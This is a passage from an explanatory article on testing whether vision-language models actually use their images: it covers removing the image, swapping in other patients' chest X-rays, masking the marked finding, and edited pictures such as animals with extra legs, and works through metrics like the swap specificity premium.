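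But the filter also deletes questions that models answer correctly by luck. Suppose every MicroVQA question required the image, and three models without images guessed independently among the five options. All three would be wrong on $0.8^3$, or 51%, of the questions, so B-Clean would delete the other 49%. If guessing worked this way on the real benchmark, the 240 questions left would be 51% of those that need the image. There would have been about 469 such questions, or 45% of the benchmark, and the filter would have deleted nearly half of them. Real models probably share many of their guesses, in which case lucky guesses would account for less of the 77% deleted and shortcuts for more.

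B-Clean also removes much of the evidence that the images helped. GPT-5.1 got about 641 MicroVQA questions right with the images and 456 without them, so at least 185 questions must have gone from wrong to right when it received the image, although ordinary variation between runs could explain some of these. Only 37 of the questions it got right with the image remained after filtering. B-Clean therefore removed at least 148 questions on which GPT-5.1 had improved, because one of the Gemini models had answered them correctly without the image.

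The score below chance has a similar explanation. GPT-5.1 got all the remaining questions wrong without the image, so whenever it repeats its earlier answer, it is wrong again. If a model used in the filtering always ignored the image and never varied its answers, it would score 0% afterward, whatever it had scored before. A model not used in the filtering would not have this disadvantage, and Asadi and colleagues warn against comparing such a model with the others. They present the cleaned scores as relative measures for the models compared.

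Even as a relative measure, the filter gave uncertain results. The order of the models changed on two benchmarks, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that success without images had inflated some of the original scores. But the two models that swapped places ended up only about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

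One way to delete fewer good questions is to check how confident the model was. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) calls a correct answer given without the image a "chance success" if the model gave every option a probability below 65%. In one example, a small model gave four possible dates for the spring equinox probabilities between 21% and 28% and happened to pick the right one. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since a model that gives 60% to the correct one of four options is surely doing better than random guessing. But it separates near-random guesses from confident answers, which B-Clean treats alike.

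### Answering from the options alone

Most multiple-choice tests of knowledge have no separate passage or image to remove, but an evaluator can withhold the question and show only the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) did this in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, testing 12 language models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science in which most questions have four options. On the six video benchmarks mentioned earlier, however, models given only the options did little better than chance.

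The usual explanation is that the options contain superficial clues. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, a Gemini model picked the correct answer, the engine, because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a kitchen item, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the answer wrong.

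Balepur and colleagues argue that such tricks explain only part of the accuracy. They classified 180 written explanations from three models and found that the models also recalled facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, and tried to work out the missing question. When a model reconstructed a question and chose the correct option, its question had the same meaning as the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, a test of college subjects. When it chose a wrong option, the figures were 9% and 13%. Superficial clues were more common in the explanations for wrong answers.

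These explanations may not describe how the models reached their answers, but they were at least consistent with the answers, since GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its explanation more than 90% of the time. Memorisation is a more serious alternative, because ARC and MMLU have been public for years and a model trained on an item could also produce a question with the right meaning. None of the reconstructed questions matched the original word for word, which is some evidence against memorisation, but Balepur and colleagues could not rule it out.

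Whether inferring the question is a flaw depends on what the test is meant to measure. A model that sees only the four answer options, infers that the topic is renewable energy and picks the right one has used some knowledge of science, so it deserves some credit on a science test. But its success is not evidence that it can read a question and answer it. Similarly, a sensible guess about a refrigerator's height without seeing the picture shows general knowledge, but not the ability to measure the refrigerator in the picture.

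A model that can answer from the options alone may still use the question when it is available. On ARC and MMLU, the models did much better with the question than without it. On SuperGPQA, a harder test of graduate subjects, a few models that answered without reasoning first, including GPT-5 Mini, scored about the same either way. Their scores with the question may come largely from the options, but similar totals don't prove this, because the models could have got different items right in the two conditions. The gap widened noticeably when these models reasoned first.

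### What a model does when it has the input

Removing the image can't show what a model does with it, because a model whose score barely falls may still use the image whenever it has one. A large fall doesn't prove that the model uses the image's content either. In the task about tall columns, a model that always gave the common answer when it received a picture and the rare answer when it didn't would drop from 77% to 23% without using anything in the picture.

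The results are clearest when no rule that ignores the input could score well. Ye and colleagues trained a model on plots of labelled points, with questions such as the x-coordinate of the lowest point. It answered 87.5% of questions correctly on new plots with 20 points, and none when a grey rectangle replaced the plot. The score of zero is partly accidental, because the model's default answers were not among the possible correct ones. But the correct coordinates vary from plot to plot, so no default answer could have come close to 87.5%, and the model must have taken the coordinates from the images.

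Developers can also train a model to decline when the image is missing. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that ordinary training gives models little reason to do so. A model that ignores the image loses only what the image adds to the question, which is little when the question makes the answer predictable, and its training data contain no blank or mismatched images. They paired each training question with four images: the correct one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of a different kind. They then trained models to answer only when shown the correct image. Across 15 versions of ten models, the rate of unsupported answers to blank or wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18% on 1,000 new questions. The trained models also declined some valid images, at rates from 3.5% to 25% in four training runs of the same model.

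This training makes a model safer when an upload fails, but it also makes the removal test much less useful. A model that declines whenever the image is blank scores zero when the image is removed, even if it uses little of the detail in the images it accepts. In these experiments, blank images no longer caused any unsupported answers. Most of the remaining unsupported answers came from wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray.

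## Swapping one case's input for another's

A model that receives a grey rectangle instead of an X-ray may be responding to the absence of an X-ray. A *swap* avoids this problem by keeping the question and giving the model a normal input of the same kind from another case, such as another patient's X-ray. The evaluator can then check whether the model's answer follows the new input.

Lotfinia and colleagues used both methods in their chest X-ray audit. When they replaced every X-ray with the same picture of random noise or the same photograph of a cat, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B said "no" every time they answered a question about whether a finding was present. Of the answers they had gotten right with the real X-rays, 25% to 41% stayed correct because "no" was the right answer for those patients. "No" is also a sensible answer to whether a photograph of a cat shows pneumonia,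 so the test shows very little about how the models read an X-ray.

### Why one swap is not enough

An answer can change after a swap because the new image looks different, even if the evidence is the same. *Modalens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange et al., 2026) asked MedGemma-27B 14 yes-or-no questions about each of 3,199 chest X-rays, then swapped the X-ray, usually for another one of the same patient, and asked again. The model changed 20.9% of its answers, which suggests that it was using the images. But in an earlier run with a slightly different prompt, it changed 14.9% of its answers when the new X-ray had a different correct answer and 17.7% when it had the same one. It also changed more answers when the two X-rays showed the chest from different directions (20.4%) than from the same direction (15.2%).

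These rates don't establish that the model's changes were unrelated to the evidence, because the trials with a new correct answer probably contain a different mix of questions. A rare finding is usually absent from both X-rays, so these trials are mostly about common findings, and the model almost always said yes to some of those, such as support devices (tubes, pacemakers and the like). The model did use the images to some extent. When the correct answer and the model's answer both changed, it was right about both X-rays 1,058 times and wrong about both 330 times, whereas these counts should be about equal if its changes had nothing to do with the findings. But it was right about both X-rays in only 11% of the trials where the correct answer changed.

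The model's use of the images also depended on whether it received the radiologist's report. With the report in the prompt, it changed only 4.3% of its answers when the image was swapped. Warning the model that the report might be wrong made hardly any difference, and when the experimenters reversed a finding in the report, the model nearly always followed the altered version. Deferring to an expert's report may be reasonable, but a swap test without the report would overestimate how much this model uses images when it has a report.

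### Two swaps for every question

Lotfinia and colleagues avoided the problem of different mixtures by applying two kinds of swap to the same questions. They tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Five receive both the image and the question: Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B, Mistral-Small-4-119B and the medical models MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B. Two language models, MedGemma-27B-text and DeepSeek-R1-7B, receive only the question and serve as controls. The eighth, RAD-DINO, is an image encoder with a simple classifier for each finding and doesn't read the question.

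The swap results come from the 1,852 questions that ask whether a finding is present. They exclude the other 696, which ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray correctly, because such a sentence has no opposite label. For each of the 1,852 questions, the researchers drew two replacement X-rays from other patients. A *same-label swap* uses an X-ray with the same correct answer, for example replacing one pneumonia patient's X-ray with another's. An *opposite-label swap* uses one with the opposite answer.

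They then calculated three measures, using only the questions that a system had answered correctly with the original X-ray:

- The *unrelated-image answer rate* (UAR) is the percentage of these answers that stay the same under the same-label swap.
- The *opposite-label flip rate* (OFR) is the percentage that change under the opposite-label swap.
- The *swap specificity premium* is SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR).

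In the last formula, 100 − UAR is how often the model's answer changes when the correct answer stays the same. SSP is therefore how much more often the model's answer changes when the correct answer changes than when it doesn't.

### What SSP measures

SSP can also be written more simply as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, both measured on the replacement X-rays. Sensitivity is the share of X-rays with a finding for which the system answers yes, and specificity is the share of X-rays without it for which the system answers no. To derive the formula, we write all the rates as fractions and let $n$ be the number of questions the system answered correctly with the original X-ray.

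1. Each question has one replacement with the finding and one without it, so there are $n$ replacements of each kind.
2. Under the same-label swap, the original answer is still correct. The system gets $n \cdot \text{UAR}$ of these replacements right.
3. Under the opposite-label swap, the original answer is now wrong. There are only two possible answers, so a changed answer is correct, and the system gets $n \cdot \text{OFR}$ of these right.
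4. The same correct answers can be counted by finding instead. The system gets $n \cdot \text{sensitivity}$ right among the X-rays with the finding and $n \cdot \text{specificity}$ among those without it.
5. The two totals must be equal, so UAR + OFR = sensitivity + specificity.

Subtracting 1 from both sides gives

$$\text{SSP} = \text{OFR} - (1 - \text{UAR}) = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1.$$

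Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, kept 74.3% of its 1,150 tested correct answers under the same-label swap and changed 48.4% of them under the opposite-label swap. It therefore answered correctly on about 1,411 of the 2,300 replacement X-rays, or 61.3%. Its SSP is 22.7.

If a system gives a question the same answer for every image, it gets exactly one of that question's two replacements right, so sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 and SSP is 0. This holds even if the fixed answer differs from question to question, as with the blind rule in the worked example, which had a balanced accuracy of 82% over the whole test. It also holds when every finding in the original test is present, because the opposite-label swap adds the missing negative cases.

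A system that answers by tossing a coin also has an average SSP of 0. It changes half of its answers under either swap, so its OFR is 50. An OFR of about 50 is therefore evidence of image use only if the UAR is much higher than 50.

The two replacements for a question are also an opposite-answer pair, so SSP is the share of pairs with both answers right minus the share with both wrong. A system with an SSP of 30 therefore got both replacements right for at least 30% of the questions.

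### Three groups of systems

| System | UAR | OFR | SSP | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 72.2% (findings only) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 68.8% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 65.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 46.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 47.9% |
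| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no image) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40.7% |

Lotfinia and colleagues decided how to group the systems before they ran the opposite-label swap. LLaVA-Med-7B ignores the image, since it answers yes to every question. The two text-only controls belong in the same group because they receive no image.

The 95% interval for the SSP of Mistral-Small-4-119B runs from −1.0 to 3.9, so its changes don't clearly follow the correct answer, and the researchers call it unstable. The model may still pick up a little from the images, because its probabilities ranked an X-ray with a finding above one without it about 57% of the time, where 50% is chance.

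The other four systems use the image, with SSPs between 22.7 and 41.8. RAD-DINO's lead is partly suspect because its classifiers had been trained on about four fifths of the replacement X-rays. All eight systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions about X-rays from another hospital.

Even the four systems that used the image kept between 40% and 52% of their correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer. A system can keep its old answer because it ignores the new X-ray or because it misreads it, and the swap can't distinguish between the two. A single SSP for each system also doesn't show how much the results varied by finding. Three of the four systems changed only 2% to 6% of their correct answers about atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), so those answers hardly depended on the image, whereas all four changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia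 and consolidation.

Scoring the new answers after an opposite-label swap is not enough on its own to show whether a model uses the image. Mistral-Small-4-119B was correct on 59.6% of the replacement X-rays, almost the same as the lowest-scoring model that used the image (59.9%), but it got there by answering no to nearly every question. The finding is present in 1,102 of the 1,852 original questions, so it is absent in 1,102 after the swap, and always answering no scores 59.5%.

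### What accuracy suggests about the same systems

The control, MedGemma-27B-text, never receives an X-ray, yet it scored 55.3% on the full set of questions. That is higher than LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral-Small-4-119B, and only three points below MedGemma-1.5-4B, which has an SSP of 29.6. The score excludes questions the control declined to answer. Counting those as errors lowers it to 49.8%, which is still above LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral-Small-4-119B.

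The control answered yes to 92.6% of the questions about findings. On the 452 questions where every finding is present, it scored 91.8%, beating even Gemma-4-26B by 4.5 points. On the 1,400 questions with a nearly even split of answers, it scored 46.4%, below the 53.6% that always answering no would score.

Better question selection and a better metric reduce the problem considerably. On the 1,976 questions that need the image, the control had a balanced accuracy of 53.0%, while the four systems that used the image scored between 57.4% and 66.0%. But the best multimodal system, Gemma-4-26B, was only 10.4 points ahead of a model given no image.

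### Hiding the evidence

A swap changes the whole image, so Lotfinia and colleagues also tested whether the systems used the right part of it. In the 452 cases where a radiologist had marked the location of the finding, they covered the marked area with a black rectangle. Because a black rectangle is unusual and might change answers wherever it is, they also covered an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. This second rectangle is a control, like the same-label swap.

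| System | Correct answers changed, marked area hidden | Correct answers changed, other area hidden |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3% | 2.8% |

Hiding the marked area had the larger effect on all four, although the difference was small for Qwen3-VL-32B and RAD-DINO. RAD-DINO has the highest SSP and the lowest rates here. It may rely on signs spread across the whole image, or on something that often accompanies a finding but lies outside the marked area.

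The rates are hard to interpret as a measure of good practice because the radiologists differed so much. On 100 of these cases, one radiologist changed 38.4% of their correct answers when the marked area was hidden, and another changed 13.3%. The radiologists were told to judge from the rest of the image if necessary, and the rest often contained enough evidence. The marked areas are also imperfect. Two radiologists examined 120 of them, and one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, while the other judged that only 47 did.

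All four systems were less confident, on average, in correct answers that changed when the marked area was hidden than in correct answers that stayed the same. The averages were 82% and 94% for Qwen3-VL-32B, and 98% and nearly 100% for Gemma-4-26B. Some difference in this direction is expected, since an answer close to the borderline is easier to change. Even so, high confidence is no sign that a model has used the marked evidence.

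### How the radiologists compared

Two radiologists answered 200 of the questions, half of them about findings that were present. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored 50.0% to 73.0%. The radiologists had the advantage of seeing the X-rays at a higher resolution.

Because this set is balanced, the scores can be converted to sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which gives 72 and 64 for the radiologists. The radiologists answered about the original X-rays, not replacements, so these figures are not SSPs. Still, they suggest that an SSP of 100 is unrealistic on this set and that RAD-DINO's 41.8 is better than it looks.

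Another set had 80 questions, many of them chosen because other models got them wrong. Every finding asked about was present, so LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering yes. The text-only control scored 83.8%. Both outscored the three radiologists, who scored between 58.8% and 81.3%.

### The visual reliance score

Many evaluators swap in a random image without checking the new image's correct answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) define the *visual reliance score* as accuracy with the real images minus accuracy after swapping each image for a random one from the same benchmark. They scored both sets of answers against the original answer key, so a model that uses the images should do worse after the swap.

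The size of the drop depends on the benchmark as well as the model. Suppose that a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability $a$ about any image, and that a share $d$ of the random images have a different correct answer from the original. Its measured accuracy after the swap is $(1-d)a + d(1-a)$, and its visual reliance score is

$$a - (1-d)a - d(1-a) = d(2a - 1).$$

A model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.40 if half of the new images have a different answer, but 0.16 if a fifth do. An evaluator who doesn't know this fraction, $d$, can't tell whether a low score comes from the model or the images.

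Zafar and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four medical benchmarks: the original, one trained further on medical questions with images, and one trained on medical questions without images. The version trained with images was the most accurate on average (58.8%, compared with 56.5% for the original) but changed the fewest answers when the image was swapped for another case's (39.8%, compared with 48.2%). Their conclusion that the other 60.2% of its answers ignored the image entirely goes too far, because a random image often has the same correct answer, in which case the model should keep its answer.

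On VQA-RAD, the training seemed to have contradictory effects, raising the visual reliance score from 0.09 to 0.17 but lowering the change rate from 43% to 29%. The paper's explanation is that the model had learned better shortcuts in the text. But a shortcut that depends only on the text gives the same answer before and after the swap, so it can't raise the score by itself.

There is a simpler explanation if all 100 questions were yes-or-no, because every answer that changed was then right with one image and wrong with the other. The original model must have been right only with the real image on 26 questions and only with the random image on 17. After training, the numbers were 23 and 6. Training mostly removed changes in which the real image led to the wrong answer, which is arguably an improvement.

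With 100 questions per benchmark, these differences could also be due to chance. On PathVQA, the version trained without images did worse with the real images (56%) than with random ones (65%). That gives a score of −0.09, but the 95% interval, from −0.21 to 0.05, includes zero.

A later paper, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026), uses the same name for a different test. It defines a shuffled image as the original cut into small squares and rearranged, which damages the image rather than swapping it for another. Its results for the same three models are almost identical to the earlier ones, so it is unclear which procedure produced them.

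The later paper also uses swapping to train a model. For each training question, the researchers found a very similar image with a different correct answer, and rewarded the model for changing its answer. Accuracy rose by 6.7 points over the original model (95% interval 0.75 to 12.5), although some of the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training data. On rearranged images, however, the trained model kept its answer 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the original. The reward didn't depend on the new answer being correct, so it could also have encouraged arbitrary changes. Rewarding the model only when it answered correctly for both images would avoid this.

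### Consistency when the question is reworded

Another common test keeps the image and rewords the question. A reliable model should give the same answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) collected about 93,000 rewordings of 26,850 questions about chest X-rays. They tested nine models, and rewording changed between 3% and 37% of the answers, depending on the model.

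But a model that always says yes is perfectly consistent. The researchers therefore also gave three models a blank image and another patient's image.

| Model | Changed by rewording | Same answer with a blank image | Changed with another patient's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

MedGemma-27B was the most consistent and depended least on the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that it is consistent partly because it answers from the text, and that there may be a trade-off between consistency and image use.

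The first suggestion is plausible, but the evidence for a trade-off is weak. CheXagent was the least consistent of the three models, yet it was less sensitive to the image than MedGemma-4B. MedGemma-4B also changed more answers than MedGemma-27B in every test, as one would expect if it were simply less stable. The researchers chose the other patient's image at random, without controlling for the correct answer. Swapping in an image with the same correct answer would have shown how many of the 30.8% were changes for no good reason.

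One of their experiments suggests that a model can become both less sensitive to rewording and more sensitive to the image. When they switched off a feature inside MedGemma-4B that responds to formal wording, changes due to rewording fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, while changes due to another patient's image rose slightly, from 30.8% to 32.4%. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

### What swaps cannot settle

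Swaps are easy to run and require only a model's answers, so they work on commercial models whose internals are secret. They also work on other kinds of input, for example by shuffling the questions given to a reward model (a model that scores other models' answers). But a controlled swap requires a correct answer for every replacement. In the chest X-ray audit, a program extracted these labels from radiologists' reports. A wrong label makes a correct response look like an error, which will usually lower the SSP of a system that reads X-rays well.

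Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacements only on the finding, so the patient, the direction of the X-ray, the other diseases and any medical devices could also differ. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, for instance, and a model that detected only drains could have a high SSP for collapsed lungs. The classifier that recognised hospitals by their metal tokens could likewise have a high SSP for pneumonia, if the hospitals differed enough in how many of their patients had it. A positive SSP shows that the answers depend on something in the image that is correlated with the correct answer, but that may not be the disease.

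Closer matching helps to some extent. On only the 680 questions where both replacements showed the chest from the same direction as the original, the SSPs of the image users fell to between 16.1 and 33.5, though all four systems remained in the same group. But an evaluator can't match two patients on everything. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) makes a closer comparison by using the same patient's image with only the finding removed.

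## Editing the input so that the correct answer changes

An evaluator can edit a single case instead of matching two, changing only the detail that decides the answer. If the question is how many people are in a photograph, the edit might remove one person. A model that uses the photograph should then lower its count by one.

The method grew out of attempts to repair benchmarks. Goyal and colleagues used an early version with pairs of similar photographs, although they looked for a second photograph instead of editing the first. Gardner and colleagues (2020) proposed *contrast sets* in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Researchers who knew a dataset well made small edits to its test items, and most of the edits changed the correct answer. A model got credit for a set only if it answered every version correctly. *NaturalBench* (2024) applies the same all-or-nothing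 scoring to questions about photographs. Each group has two photographs and two questions, and each question has a different answer for each photograph. A model that ignores the photographs and gives each question the same answer both times can get two of the four answers right, but never all four.

### Edits that should and should not change the answer

A model can pass a test made up only of answer-changing edits for the wrong reason. For example, it might answer correctly on unedited pictures but reverse its yes-or-no answer whenever a picture looks altered. It would then get every edited picture right without having examined the detail that changed. Evaluators therefore also need edits that should not change the answer, such as repainting the wall behind the people in the photograph. These edits aren't enough on their own either, because a model that always gives the same answer would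 pass all of them. The two kinds of edit correspond to opposite-label and same-label swaps, but an edited input differs from the original in far fewer ways than a swapped one does.

Dassen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding on Request*, used both kinds. They gave models a picture and a caption that contradicted each other, such as a purple frog described as green, and told the model which of the two to follow. If $x$ is the original input with correct answer $y$, $x'$ is the input after an edit to the requested source, with correct answer $y'$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the input after an edit to the other source, their two measures are

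$$\text{FLIP} = \Pr[f(x) = y \text{ and } f(x') = y'], \qquad \text{STAY} = \Pr[f(x) = y \text{ and } f(\tilde{x}) = y].$$

Neither score can exceed accuracy, because both require the original answer to be right. The researchers changed the purple frog to orange rather than green because a model that followed the caption would have been right about a green frog by accident.

The table shows averages for three small models on four benchmarks, when ordinary instructions told the models which source to use.

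| Requested source | Accuracy | FLIP | STAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | .555 | .367 | .455 |
| Caption | .848 | .784 | .799 |

When told to use the picture, the models failed to follow edits to it for about a third of the items they had first answered correctly. They also abandoned about 18% of their correct answers when only the caption changed. They were much better at following a caption. Because the caption could distract the models, these results may overstate how often they would miss a change in a picture without one.

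In a harder test, Dassen and colleagues paired frames from the same news video. A different person or thing played the same role in the event in the second frame, so other details changed too. The models answered correctly for about 50% to 66% of individual frames, but most of their FLIP scores for pictures were near or below .25, which the researchers treat as chance. Whether .25 is chance depends on the number of possible answers. With two options, guessing gets both frames right 25% of the time, but then 50% accuracy on individual frames is also no better than chance. With four options, guessing gets both right only about 6% of the time, so a FLIP of .20 would be some evidence that the model used the picture.

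### Opposite-truth pairs

The study by Ma and colleagues avoids this uncertainty about chance. It uses 48 pairs of photographs, each with a claim, such as that a cup is to the left of a bowl, that is true of only one photograph in the pair. When the researchers replaced both photographs with the same grey picture, five models scored exactly 50% and got no pair right. This result was guaranteed because the two requests in each pair were now identical, and the researchers sent the request only once and scored the answer against both photographs.

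The same five models differed a lot with the real photographs. Let $a$ be accuracy and $R$ be pair accuracy. The earlier identity $R - D = 2a - 1$ then implies that a model gave the same answer for both photographs in a fraction $2(a - R)$ of the pairs. The last column of the table applies this formula to the published scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Both photographs right | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
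| Qwen2 | 85.7% | 72.9% | 26% |
| Qwen3 | 81.5% | 67.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.7% | 65.1% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 35.4% | 60% |
| LLaVA | 53.7% | 15.6% | 76% |

GPT-4o gave the same answer for both photographs in 60% of pairs, although its accuracy of 65.6% could be mistaken for a mediocre ability to tell left from right. LLaVA seems to have mostly repeated its answers rather than guessed at random, since random guessing would give the same answer in only half of the pairs.

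In the same study, the measured benefit of the photographs depended on how the experimenters removed them. GPT-4o scored 15.6 points higher with the photographs than with the grey picture, but 65.6 points higher than with no picture at all, because without one it stopped answering in the required format and scored zero. Pairs are more informative than removing the image because pair accuracy, which was 35.4% for GPT-4o, doesn't depend on how the image is blanked out.

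The sample is small, at 48 pairs, and the photographs are natural rather than edited, so the two in a pair can differ in many ways besides the position of the cup. These other differences matter less than they did with X-rays, because it is hard to think of a shortcut that would reveal which side of a bowl a cup is on.

### Replacing the object in the question

Lan and colleagues edited pictures from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present in a picture. They used only pictures that contained the object, and either blacked out the object's pixels, blacked out the whole rectangle around it, or had Gemini-3 replace it with something unrelated.

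On the unedited pictures, the models answered yes 93% to 99% of the time. This fell to between 67% and 94% when only the object's pixels were black, and to between 44% and 84% with the black rectangle. Blackening only the object's pixels leaves its outline visible, and a black glove shape on a baseball player's hand is reasonable evidence of a glove. Replacing the object is a stricter test because the correct answer becomes no. Six models still answered yes in 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) to 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of cases. Some of these answers could be correct, if an edit was incomplete or the picture contained a second glove.

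The models said yes far less often after the replacement. The researchers also measured the *decision margin*, $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$, which is positive when the model prefers yes. It fell after every kind of edit, but stayed well above its level with no image. So a model can become less confident that there is a glove without changing its answer, and a change rate would not capture this. The rest of the scene seems to have supported a yes answer, since a baseball field makes a glove likely. A model that relies on the field is using the picture, but not the part that the question is about.

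### Animals with an extra leg

Some edits contradict what almost every picture of the subject shows. For their benchmark VLMBias, Vo, Dang and colleagues (*Vision Language Models are Biased*, 2025) added a leg to 91 animals, a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and a row or column to familiar game boards, among other changes. They asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

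The researchers tested five models, including o3 and Gemini-2.5 Pro. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but they averaged 17% on the altered ones. Their accuracy was 1.0% on the three-legged birds and 2.5% on the five-legged mammals. Across all the tasks, 75.7% of the answers matched what the researchers had predicted from the familiar version.

A model that recognises a dog can answer "four" without counting its legs. A perfect score on the originals therefore shows only that the models have learned what dogs normally look like, not that they can count.

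Newer models still make this mistake. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four, and used four-option questions to test 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5.

| | Original pictures | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority of 25) | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
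| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | not needed here | 64.6% |

The table lists Gemma-4-31B only for the edited pictures, where it had the highest score. The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the edited pictures and some other wrong count for 11.4%. The usual count therefore made up 77% of their errors, whereas about a third would be expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random.

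The jump from 17% in 2025 to about 50% in 2026 isn't a reliable measure of progress. The two studies used different pictures, and a rabbit with four ears may be easier to notice than a dog with five legs. Alzahrani and colleagues also got their main results with the models' reasoning switched off, and neither GPT-5.6 Luna nor Sonnet 5 is its maker's strongest model as of late 2026.

### Altered mathematics problems

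The same design works for text. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a public collection of competition problems, and edited each one in two ways. In the simple version, the original solution method still works but gives a different answer. In the hard version, a small change to the wording makes the original method fail.

A model that had memorised the answers would fail both versions, while one that had memorised the methods would fail only the hard one. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points on the hard version. Part of this loss may not be due to memorisation, since many of the hard versions are inherently more difficult. Much stronger systems have since replaced o1-mini, so its result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

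### Strong expectations and poor eyesight

One objection to testing models with pictures of five-legged dogs is that such pictures are extremely unusual. A model might detect what look like five legs and reasonably treat that count as a misreading.

Suppose that one dog picture in 1,000 shows five legs and the rest show four. The model reads "five" for 90% of the five-legged dogs and, by mistake, for 2% of the four-legged ones. When it reads "five", the probability that the dog really has five legs is

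$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.02} \approx 4\%.$$

The model should therefore answer "four". It would score zero on a test of five-legged dogs, even though it reads 90% of them correctly. All its errors would be the familiar answer, "four", so errors concentrated on that answer show that the model has a strong expectation, but not that it ignored the legs.

If a warning made the model treat the two counts as equally likely beforehand, the same reading would raise the probability of five legs to 98%, and the model's score should rise to about 90%. Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw, but average accuracy rose by only 4.3 points. Either the models read the images much less accurately than in this example, or they could not set the expectation aside when told to.

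Researchers have tried several other ways to help models. For example, *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), a benchmark of altered images, also tested models by showing them the original and altered images together.

| Help given | Models | Gain on altered pictures, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Background removed | 5 models of early 2025 | 21.1 |
| Everything blurred except the counted parts | 16 | 4.3 |
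| Warning about altered images | 16 | 4.3 |
| Reasoning before answering | 4 | 3.8 |
| More internal weight on the counted parts | 14 | 3.3 |
| Original shown alongside | GPT-5 | 7.8 |
| Original shown alongside | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 |

Blurring the rest of the picture makes the animal harder to recognise but leaves its legs countable, so the gain suggests that recognition causes some of the errors. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question barely changed the results, so the models must have got their expectation from the input picture, without using the evidence in it that decides the answer.

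Increasing the weight on the counted parts adds no information to the picture, so Alzahrani and colleagues conclude from the gain that the models already had some of the evidence and underused it. This is plausible, but the gain is small and probably overstated, because they tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best.

Other results suggest poor perception. Accuracy on the edited pictures was 69% when the correct count was two but 20% when it was seven or more, which suggests that counting itself was difficult. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, GPT-5 answered 15.1% of the counting questions correctly, and still only 26.7% when it was also given the original image for comparison.

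The good human scores rule out ambiguous pictures, but they don't show that the models can see the detail. To test that, an evaluator needs to ask for the same count on an object with no usual number of parts, drawn at the same size and in the same style. If the model does well on that object but fails on the dog, expectation is the likely cause, whereas if it fails on both, it probably can't count the parts. An edit made with the same software that leaves the correct answer unchanged would show whether editing itself affects the model's answers.

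Vo and colleagues partly removed the influence of outside knowledge by inventing grids in which one cell breaks the pattern of the others. The models often answered as though that cell followed the pattern too. So the rest of a picture can create an expectation that overrides the decisive detail.

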